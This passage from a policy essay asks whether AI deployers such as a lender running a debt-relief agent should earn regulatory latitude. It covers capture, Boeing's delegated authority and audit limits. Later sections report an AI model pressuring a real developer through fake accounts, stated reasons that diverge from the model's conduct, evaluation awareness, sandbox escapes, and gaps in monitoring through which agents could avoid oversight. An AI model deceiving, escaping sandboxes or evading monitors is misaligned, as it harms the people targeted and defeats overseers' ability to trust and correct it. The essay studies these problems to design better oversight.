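Latitude would avoid a problem in New York, where an employer loses little by publishing no audit, because a lender that submitted no evidence would stay under ordinary oversight. Lenders that did apply could still choose flattering evidence, so the FCA should define the measure and draw the sample itself. For the relief agent, it should sample every conversation in which a borrower mentions trouble paying, including those that ended without a formal request. Otherwise it would miss any borrowers the agent had talked out of applying. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive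 of audits, because some employers had erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Nobody has tested these measures for AI, but the back-checks in Gujarat, in which colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors, followed a similar principle.

### Withholding bad news

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, built and operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 California gave it much more latitude by allowing it to charge for driverless rides at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

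More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met federal safety officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody then told the regulators what they might have missed. Cruise's written crash reports to the federal government also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and concluded that staff had not set out to deceive regulators in the meetings. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

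California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later received a $1.5 million federal civil penalty and a $500,000 federal criminal fine, both small compared with the loss of the permits.

The threat of losing latitude may encourage a firm to hide a fault. Suppose latitude is worth £1 million to the lender, and the FCA has a one-in-five chance of discovering a fault the lender conceals. If the FCA withdraws latitude after any serious fault, disclosure costs the lender £1 million. Concealment costs an expected £200,000 plus a fifth of any fine for it, so the fine would have to exceed £4 million to make disclosure cheaper. If a disclosed fault instead leads to a temporary restriction costing the lender £100,000, disclosure is cheaper even without a fine, provided that a lender caught concealing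 a fault still loses its latitude.

This gentler treatment isn't possible when a fault is so dangerous that the regulator has to stop the AI at once, as California arguably had to with Cruise. In those cases the regulator needs information that doesn't pass through the firm's managers. The FCA could require direct access to the agent's logs as a condition of giving a firm latitude, and compare them with complaints from borrowers and reports from debt advice charities. It could also protect employees who report what their managers left out.

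## Regulatory capture and the will to withdraw latitude

California took away Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. The fifth premise is that regulators will withdraw latitude like this whenever they should, even if the firm is large, the harm is hard to see and an official has to reverse her own decision. The record so far gives reason to doubt this. OSHA left 17 worksites in its programme until their next scheduled review even though workers had died there, and Federal Reserve supervisors were slow to make Silicon Valley Bank fix problems they had already found.

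### What counts as capture

Critics often attribute such inaction to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. An industry can profit from the state's powers, for example if officials keep out its competitors, so it offers politicians votes and money in return for favourable rules. The public bears the cost, but each person loses too little to fight it. If latitude saved a lender £1 million a year and cost 50,000 borrowers £30 each through wrongful refusals, the borrowers would lose £1.5 million in total, more than the lender gained. But the lender would willingly spend £100,000 on lobbying to keep its latitude, while hardly any borrower would give up a day's work to save £30.

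Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that protect established firms. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that also covers weak rules and weak enforcement. It defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes policies that industry wanted but that serve the public, as well as bad policies that no company asked for.

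Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought people diagnosed capture too readily, so they set a stricter standard in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser should first say what the public interest required, then show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

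Suppose the lender's monthly reports show wrongful refusals doubling over half a year, and the FCA still lets the agent work alone. Capture is only one possible reason:

| Reason for inaction | What an investigator would find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The lender lobbied senior officials, who overruled the staff who wanted to act | Moving the decision to other officials |
| Shared outlook | Officials already saw the matter as the lender did, and nobody had to lobby them | Reviewers from outside the industry |
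| Honest error | The decision was reasonable given what officials knew | Better evidence |
| Lack of staff | Nobody had read the reports | More staff, or a rule that takes effect without them |

Some scholars call a shared outlook "cultural capture", though by Carpenter and Moss's standard it would count as capture only if the industry had worked to create it. The borrower is equally unprotected in all four cases, so the distinction matters more to whoever designs the scheme, because a ban on gifts to officials doesn't solve the problem of unread reports.

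### Why earned latitude is vulnerable

Earned latitude depends on a supervisor's judgement of quality, so others will find it hard to show that she judged wrongly. She also meets the lender's managers often and may depend on them to explain how the agent works. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists overlapping professional networks and reliance on the industry's own information among the subtler routes to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk of capture is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI.

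Withdrawing latitude may also mean admitting a mistake. Suppose we measure harm to a supervisor in points. If she withdraws a lender's latitude, she suffers 8 points of harm from the time and trouble of a dispute with the lender, and 12 from the embarrassment of explaining why she approved it, for a total of 20. If she does nothing, there is a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that would harm her by 100 points, so the expected harm is 10. She therefore waits, even though the harm to borrowers might be far greater than either figure. The lender keeps its latitude, but this isn't capture, because the lender hasn't influenced her.

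### Boeing's delegated authority

Aviation provides the best-documented case of a regulator trusting a company to check itself, withdrawing part of that trust and then returning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies do some of its certification work. At Boeing, a unit that the FAA describes as independent within the company does this work. Its members are Boeing employees, however, and the House Transportation Committee (2020) listed their "inherent conflicts of interest" among the main subjects of its investigation into the 737 MAX.

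The FAA approved the first MAX model in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, blames regulatory capture for "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Its most direct evidence, recounted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Staff for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced FAA tests of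 how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed an inspector general's review.

These findings nearly meet the stricter standard, because they describe both what Boeing did and how officials responded. The case for capture is weaker for the approval of MCAS itself. The best-known disputes in which managers overruled experts were about rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the Boeing 787. With MCAS, the FAA seems not to have known what it was approving. According to the House investigation, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and so avoided closer scrutiny (Good Morning America quotes the passage). The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees,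 as World of Aviation reports. The FAA and Boeing had nevertheless followed the established process. Concealment and understaffing could explain much of this without capture.

Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator at the time, conceded that the certification system had room for improvement but denied that it was broken. In the audit *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general doubted that the agency could reliably spot the next high-risk problem at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

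In 2019, after the second crash, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. Such a certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate and is the last step before delivery. In 2022 the FAA did the same for the 787 because of production faults. This second withdrawal is some evidence for the fifth premise, since the agency acted against a very large company without waiting for a crash. But the FAA never ended Boeing's general authority, and in May 2025 it renewed that authority for three years.

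The FAA returned the authority to issue certificates to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft, according to an FAA statement (2025). The FAA then let Boeing issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, because over eight months it had seen comparable findings about production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own (FAA announcement, 2026). The change does not restore Boeing's authority to approve the designs, according to Airways.

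Alternating weeks is a good way to test whether a firm deserves latitude, because the regulator can compare the firm's checks with its own on similar products. The FCA could similarly have people decide relief requests one week and the agent the next, then send a sample from both to the same outside reviewers. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, and it may be less careful now that the comparison is over. The announcement also gives no figures for the findings and doesn't specify what would make the FAA take the authority back.

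Withdrawing latitude does not by itself make a product safe. FAA inspectors took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the Boeing 737 MAX from the company in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel still blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The accident supports the FAA's argument that inspectors are more useful earlier in production than at the final check.

### Influence over AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, such as persuading officials to worry about losing a race with China, as an important channel of influence. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, and nine mentioned companies controlling what officials learn. Most were more worried about weak regulation, or none, than about rules that shut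 out competitors. Most also did not think American AI policy was already captured.

One interviewee in the study described companies "selectively sharing examples of proactive, responsible use", partly to show that there was less need for regulators to intervene. Letting lenders apply for latitude by demonstrating good governance encourages them to do the same. The study otherwise offers little evidence about withdrawing latitude, because it covers how companies influence new policy and there was hardly any AI regulation to enforce at the time.

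*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 instances. One of the two most common kinds was the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". That shows how widespread the industry's arguments are, but a company can make an argument without capturing anyone, and some of the arguments may be right. The count would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of evidence for capture.

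AI companies lobby the government and hire its former officials. Spending on AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, had identified 98 senior members of the Biden administration at AI companies by August. The Project, which campaigns against such moves, soon raised its count to more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI. It doesn't say what share of senior officials this represents, and a later job doesn't prove that an official favoured the company while in government. But a supervisor who hopes to work for a firm has a reason not to anger it.

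Governments also need people who understand AI, and many of those people work in the industry. The US government is hiring 1,000 engineers and other specialists through its Tech Force. Technology companies can nominate employees, and after two years members can apply for jobs at those companies (Fortune (2026)). This gives agencies expertise they would struggle to get otherwise, but some recruits may expect to return to companies that their agencies deal with.

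Excluding people who have worked in the industry has drawbacks too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. In a letter, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complains that Burns lasted four days and his successor three months. Khanna suspects that the motive was hostility to Anthropic more than concern about conflicts of interest. Whatever the reason, a testing centre that keeps losing its director is poorly placed to challenge companies.

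Wei and colleagues suggest stricter limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving office, balanced against the need for expertise. One of their interviewees said that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise a conflict of interest. All of this evidence is about developers and national policy, but the FCA's supervisors may face the same problem in two ways, because they depend on lenders to explain how an agent is used and on model developers to explain how it works.

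### Tripartism

Braithwaite regards a third party as essential to responsive regulation. Without one, he argues, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". In the tripartism that he and Ayres proposed, a public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

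For the relief agent, the third party could be a debt advice charity. It would see the lender's monthly error rates and take part in the FCA's reviews of the lender's latitude. If the FCA ignored a doubling of wrongful refusals, the charity could itself ask a court to enforce the conditions. The lender would then gain less by winning over its supervisor, because it would have to win over the charity too. The supervisor in the earlier example would also be more likely to act, because a charity that can see the reports makes a scandal more likely. If the chance of a scandal rose from one in ten to one in four, her expected loss from waiting would be 25, more than the 20 she would lose by acting.

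There are several objections:

- A company can capture the group as well. Some large British debt charities already get much of their income from creditors. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to let rival groups compete for the role, so that one that became too friendly with the industry could lose it.
- The group may be too hostile rather than too friendly. In Scholz's game, a firm cooperates because it expects the agency to be flexible in return, and a charity that sued over every fault would end that flexibility.
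- Case files contain borrowers' private details, and the lender's controls may be commercially sensitive. The charity could work from anonymised samples, though it might miss problems that are visible only in a full file.
- Few charities can assess an AI agent. A levy on lenders with latitude could pay for experts, as long as the lenders had no say in which ones.
- Nobody elected the charity, and its clients are not the only people affected. Borrowers who get relief faster because the agent works alone have an interest in the latitude too.

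The right to sue is the most disruptive part of the proposal, while access to information is probably the most useful. A charity that can see the error rates can complain to journalists and members of Parliament without going to court.

### Making withdrawal easier

A regulator can also bind itself in advance with an automatic rule. If the error rate in an independent sample passed a published limit, the agent would return to the approver stage, where a person signs off each refusal. Officials would then have to justify restoring latitude rather than removing it. OSHA now does something similar after a death at a worksite in its programme. The rule would also have applied to the reports that nobody read.

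But an automatic rule covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw, and it gives the lender a strong reason to keep bad results out of the sample. Its penalties also have to be severe enough, and the capital penalties for banks' trading models were not. The rule still leaves an opportunity for capture, because an industry can lobby to change it. The Federal Reserve's new definition of a "well managed" bank shows how much can depend on one threshold, whatever the reason for changing it.

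An easier safeguard is to make regulators publish their reasons. If the FCA had to explain every decision to grant, keep or withdraw latitude, outsiders could notice when it treated two similar lenders differently. OSHA's files didn't even record why sites had stayed in its programme after deaths. Officials might write the same vague paragraph each time, so the reasons should include the error rate and the limit that applied.

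Rotation moves supervisors to different firms every few years. In the earlier example, a new supervisor has no mistake of her own to admit, so she loses 8 by withdrawing latitude and 10 by waiting, and she withdraws it. But if she expects to move on before half of the possible scandals break, she loses only 5 by waiting, and she leaves the problem to her successor. Rotation also wastes expertise, and regulators have little AI expertise to spare. It isn't enough by itself, either. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but its auditors still passed many readings that were over the limit.

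Outside review is the best protection against a shared outlook. After the MAX crashes, House lawmakers proposed tighter FAA control over delegated approvals and an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House bill takes aim at FAA’s delegation of oversight to Boeing* (2020). Congress passed a version of the bill that year. Such reviews are thorough but usually start after the harm. *Regulatory Markets* proposes permanent outside review, in which AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators and the government supervises perhaps five or ten of these regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This would also give the government several sources of information. But the paper warns that private regulators might help their customers cheat, as Gujarat's auditors did.

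A reasonable approach would be to suspend latitude automatically after any of a few serious events, then have an official who had not granted it decide whether to restore it and publish the reasons. The suspension has to cover agents already at work. When the FAA stopped Boeing from certifying new aircraft, this did not affect those already flying, which regulators had to ground separately.

None of these measures solves the problem of a lender that has dismissed its relief team. The FAA could take over Boeing's certificates because it had inspectors who knew how to issue them, but the FCA has nobody who can answer thousands of borrowers. A supervisor might then keep the agent running because stopping it would hurt people sooner than leaving it on. Latitude should therefore be conditional on the lender keeping enough trained staff to take over, and this should be tested by switching the agent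 off for a few days each year. If people always review at least one refusal in ten, some employees will stay in practice. Keeping these staff reduces what the lender saves, so latitude becomes a weaker incentive, but without them the threat of withdrawal is hardly credible.

### Small firms

Large firms have an advantage even if no official favours them. Lai (2026) notes in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the regulator's latest paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. The main reason is probably that much of the cost of good governance, and of proving it, is fixed.

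Suppose it costs any lender £200,000 a year to produce the evidence needed to qualify for latitude, and latitude saves £2 on each relief request. A lender needs 100,000 requests a year to break even. One with 500,000 requests gains £800,000, while one with 20,000 would lose £160,000, so it doesn't apply. Yet the small lender may be more careful. Its owner might read every refusal herself, which protects borrowers well but doesn't look like a governance system.

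The large lender also meets its supervisor more often, can afford to hire former officials, and is harder to demote because more borrowers depend on it. It might even lobby for stricter evidence requirements, knowing that its small competitors can't afford to meet them, which would be capture in Stigler's original sense. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected large AI companies of wanting to turn their existing practices into law for the same reason.

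Supporters of latitude reply that uniform rules burden small firms too. If every lender needed a £100,000 audit, the large lender would pay 20p per request and the small one £5, and the small lender couldn't opt out as it can by not applying for latitude. The reply is fair for rules with a fixed cost, such as audits, policies and named managers. It doesn't work for a rule that a person must review each refusal, because that cost rises with the number of refusals and so is roughly the same per borrower at any lender.

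A regulator can reduce the unfairness by making the proof cheaper. The FCA could sample the cases and re-decide them itself, then charge each lender according to its number of requests. Small lenders that use the same agent could share one technical assessment, though each would still have to show that its own staff could take over. If a small lender then failed the test because its agent made more mistakes, it could not fairly complain about losing the latitude that its larger competitor kept.

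## Why an AI deployer's governance is hard to verify

The sixth premise is that the case for latitude also holds for AI agents. Many of the safeguards suggested so far depend on outsiders re-deciding a sample of the lender's cases. If employees had made the original decisions, a good result this year would be decent evidence about next year, because most of them would still work there. The same result is weaker evidence for an AI agent, because the lender may not know how the agent works and an update can change it overnight.

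### What the lender doesn't know

The FCA would expect the lender to identify its agent's risks, but other companies hold much of the information it needs. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains a model, another company adapts it for a trade, and a firm like the lender uses it. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how anyone will use it. Although the lender knows its borrowers, it may not know about faults that its suppliers have found. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or may not have noticed it, and some risks appear only when several companies' technologies work together.

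Suppose a software company adapts a model into an agent for lenders and sets it to answer quickly, because its customers complain about slow service. The model's developer knows that this setting makes the model less reliable towards the end of long messages, and the lender knows that borrowers in trouble often apologise at length before mentioning an illness. None of the three knows enough to predict that the agent will refuse sick borrowers.

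*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen these information gaps between companies, and that requiring suppliers to disclose more is not enough when responsibility is spread over so many firms.

For decades, banks have bought software they don't fully understand, and regulators hold them responsible for it. That is reasonable for deciding who should compensate a borrower. But a lender would get latitude for identifying and controlling risks, and it can't identify a risk that only its supplier could know about. The FCA could grant latitude only to lenders whose suppliers tell them about known faults and planned changes. A large bank might be able to negotiate a contract that requires this, but a small lender that rents its agent on standard terms probably couldn't.

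### Evidence that goes out of date

Suppose the FCA wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's refusals are wrong. Even if the outsiders find no mistakes, they have to re-decide about 300 refusals, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 50 a week, this takes six weeks. If the supplier updates the model every eight weeks, the FCA has enough evidence about each version only for its last two weeks in use.

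A relief team also changes, but usually one person at a time. Updating an AI system is more like replacing the whole team overnight with people who make different mistakes. The new version may be better on average but worse for some borrowers, such as those who write in poor English.

New tools or instructions, like model updates, can change what an agent does. Reed and colleagues also cite research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. When this happens, the lender's staff may have no specific date on which they should have retested the agent.

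Evidence from one setting also may not apply in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in an office, where it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pushed for them. Months later, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

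It is hard for small lenders to share one technical assessment of an agent they all use, because their borrowers can differ. One lender's borrowers may mostly have salaries, while another's are self-employed and have irregular incomes that the agent misreads. The second lender would have to test the agent on its own borrowers.

### Stated reasons and human reviewers

Reed and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning can be plausible without being true. So even if the lender had its agent give a reason for every refusal, reading those reasons might not tell the FCA why the agent refused.

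A recent incident shows that an AI model's stated reasons and its conduct can diverge. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model went outside the test and used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models produced similar results.

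A relief agent does much less dangerous work, so this case is not evidence that it would attack anyone. But if a model's stated reasons can be wrong in a case this serious, the FCA shouldn't rely on them in routine ones. The agent might record that it refused a borrower relief because her income covered the instalments, when it would have granted relief to someone with the same income who spelled better. An inspector who read only the agent's explanations could miss that spelling had affected the decision.

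Human reviewers are meant to catch such refusals, but they may approve them out of habit. Reed and colleagues note that firms are responsible for preventing this through training and how they organise work. The FCA would not learn much from training records. A better test is to plant mistakes, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of weapons that aren't there. Suppose the lender mixes 100 refusals it knows to be wrong into the queue, and employees stop 35 of them. If 4% of the agent's refusals are wrong and employees catch real mistakes at the same rate, 2.6% of its refusals will be mistakes that still reach borrowers.

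This test costs little to run, and a lender can't pass it by writing a policy. But employees may read more carefully when they expect planted cases, so the lender should plant a few throughout the year.

### Agents that recognise a test

AI models can also detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that models may behave more safely when they recognise a test. This weakens "black-box" evaluations, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

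Recent models often recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Using tools that examine the model's internal workings, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The AISI and Anthropic figures are not directly comparable, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without this affecting what it does.

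Good test results are hard to interpret without knowing how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of this effect. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The new model may really be safer, or it may be better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicion of tests makes its behaviour elsewhere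 harder to predict.

At the relief desk, evaluation awareness is a minor problem if outsiders re-decide cases the agent has already handled, because the agent was doing its ordinary work at the time. But the FCA would also want to know beforehand what the agent does if a borrower threatens to harm himself, or if an attached document contains a hidden instruction to cancel a debt. It can't wait for these situations to arise by chance, so it needs invented tests, which the agent might recognise.

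More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard version. The FCA could similarly base its tests on real conversations with the names removed. But in a later set of safety tests, UK AISI still couldn't rule out that models had behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated.

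### What outsiders found at OpenAI and Anthropic

An assessor with enough access can examine a firm's controls directly instead of relying on tests of the model. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can finish alone, reviewed two leading developers this way and published the results in October 2026. It had very different degrees of access at the two companies.

A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they had access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several ways in which an agent could, in principle, have avoided monitoring,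 and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

METR estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). By that estimate, 6% to 25% of the traffic was outside the system. Even with access to the code, METR couldn't narrow this range, whose upper end is about four times its lower end.

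Still, an inspector would probably learn less from a policy or a certificate. The exercise could not establish whether OpenAI has since solved the problems. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The findings were also three months old when METR published them, and they describe the system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it.

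Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access when they reviewed Anthropic. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the company's internal version of a risk report from August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

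This result would be awkward for a regulator deciding on latitude, because good governance was not the main reason the risk was low. The risk could therefore rise as the models became more capable, even if the company's controls stayed the same. A lender might likewise have few wrongful refusals because its agent handles only simple cases. The FCA should then be wary of letting the agent take on hard ones.

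Deeper access doesn't always give a clear answer. In November METR published two assessments of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so readers must largely take METR's reasoning on trust.

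### What an assessor could establish at the lender

These reviews were of companies that built their own models. A lender that rents its agent can't give an assessor nearly as much:

| What the FCA might ask | What the lender can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a refusal wrong? | A sample that outsiders have re-decided | Little, if the sample is fair |
| Do employees catch mistakes? | How many planted mistakes they stopped | Whether they are as careful with real cases |
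| Will the next version be as good? | Results from running it on past cases, once the supplier provides it | What the supplier changed |
| Does the agent behave differently in tests? | A comparison of test cases with ordinary work | What happens inside the model |
| Could the agent get round its limits? | Its permissions, and logs from the lender's own systems | Faults in the supplier's systems |

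A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can show an assessor more, because it can keep the same version for as long as it likes and let the assessor examine the model's internal workings. But it has to secure and maintain the model itself, which a small lender may do badly.

An assessor should state how much confidence their access justifies, whatever that access is. Accountants already do this. An auditor who gives "limited assurance" has found nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, while one who gives "reasonable assurance" has done enough work to say that they are fairly stated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for the most advanced AI developers. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest involves continuous checks that should hold up even if the company is trying to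 deceive the auditor.

An assessor of the relief desk who had only read the lender's policies and interviewed its managers could give a low level of assurance. She could give a higher level if she drew her own sample, planted mistakes in the review queue and could read the logs at any time. To rule out deception by the lender, she would also need records that the lender couldn't edit, and for some questions she would need the developer's cooperation.

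Developers have started to give outsiders that kind of access, at least for their own risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning text. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in the Japanese press. No developer could give this access to every lender that uses its model, so lenders would have to rely on a shared assessment of the model.

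The law is moving towards regular audits of developers. Illinois will be the first American state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A British lender could show the FCA its developer's audit, much as firms already pass on security audits of their cloud suppliers. This would probably help only a little, because an audit aimed at catastrophic risks is unlikely to cover whether the model detects a mention of illness in the last line of an email.

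### Governance that changes how agents behave

At least one governance measure has improved the conduct of AI agents in experiments. The lender might split its relief work among a team of agents, one to read the message, another to check the account and a third to write the reply. Each might rely on the others to notice that the borrower is ill. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied software and consulting tasks on which teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from this diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on.

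Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. These results are encouraging for the third premise, that better governance means less harm, because simply assigning responsibility can change what agents do.

The result is less encouraging for an inspector who works from documents. Agents that criticise each other's work sound at least as well governed in a document as agents with a named lead, so she might well have given the lender credit for the wrong arrangement. To find out whether a measure works, she would have to see how the team of agents handles the same cases with and without it. The result might also differ for lending, or for the next model.

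### When many lenders use the same model

A rough calculation shows how much Mills's warning about shared models could matter. Suppose each of ten lenders has a 5% chance in any year of an episode in which its agent wrongly refuses a large group of borrowers. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least five of the ten have such an episode in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If the cause is always a fault in a model they all use, the chance is 1 in 20. Each lender's own risk is the same in both cases. (The real figure would lie somewhere in between, because lenders give their agents different instructions and limits.)

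A shared fault is also harder to notice. Plosser and Santos could identify banks with unusually low risk estimates by comparing them with the median bank, but that method can't detect a mistake that every bank makes. A lender can have the same problem when it uses AI to monitor its agent, which UK AISI describes as typical practice. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, both may overlook the same mention of an illness in an email.

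Latitude could make this worse. If the FCA had approved several lenders that used one well-tested agent, others would have good reason to choose it too. Stronger evidence for that agent would therefore lead more borrowers to depend on it. If a fault later emerged, the FCA would have to withdraw latitude from all these lenders at once, when their relief teams would be short of staff and debt charities would be busy.

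One response is to limit the share of borrowers whose requests any one model can refuse without human review. Another is to stagger updates, so that half the lenders keep the old version for a few weeks. The FCA could then compare the two groups and might catch a fault before it reached every lender. But lenders couldn't delay an urgent security fix, and many don't control when their supplier updates the model.

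### Can logs and retesting solve the problem?

Supporters of latitude can reply that agents are in some ways easier to check than people. A lender can log every message an agent reads and every change it makes, but it can't record everything an employee notices while deciding a case. Before switching to a new version of the agent, the lender can run that version overnight on last month's cases, which could replace much of the six-week wait for evidence. The lender can also rerun a refused case with only the borrower's spelling corrected to see whether the agent still refuses her, a test that wouldn't work on an employee, who can't be made to forget the case before deciding it again.

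Logs have already been useful in serious incidents. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers and have left a lot of evidence. He links to an OpenAI report of one case in which the company's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the agent about two and a half hours after that. An agent that refused 200 borrowers an hour would refuse about 500 more in that time.

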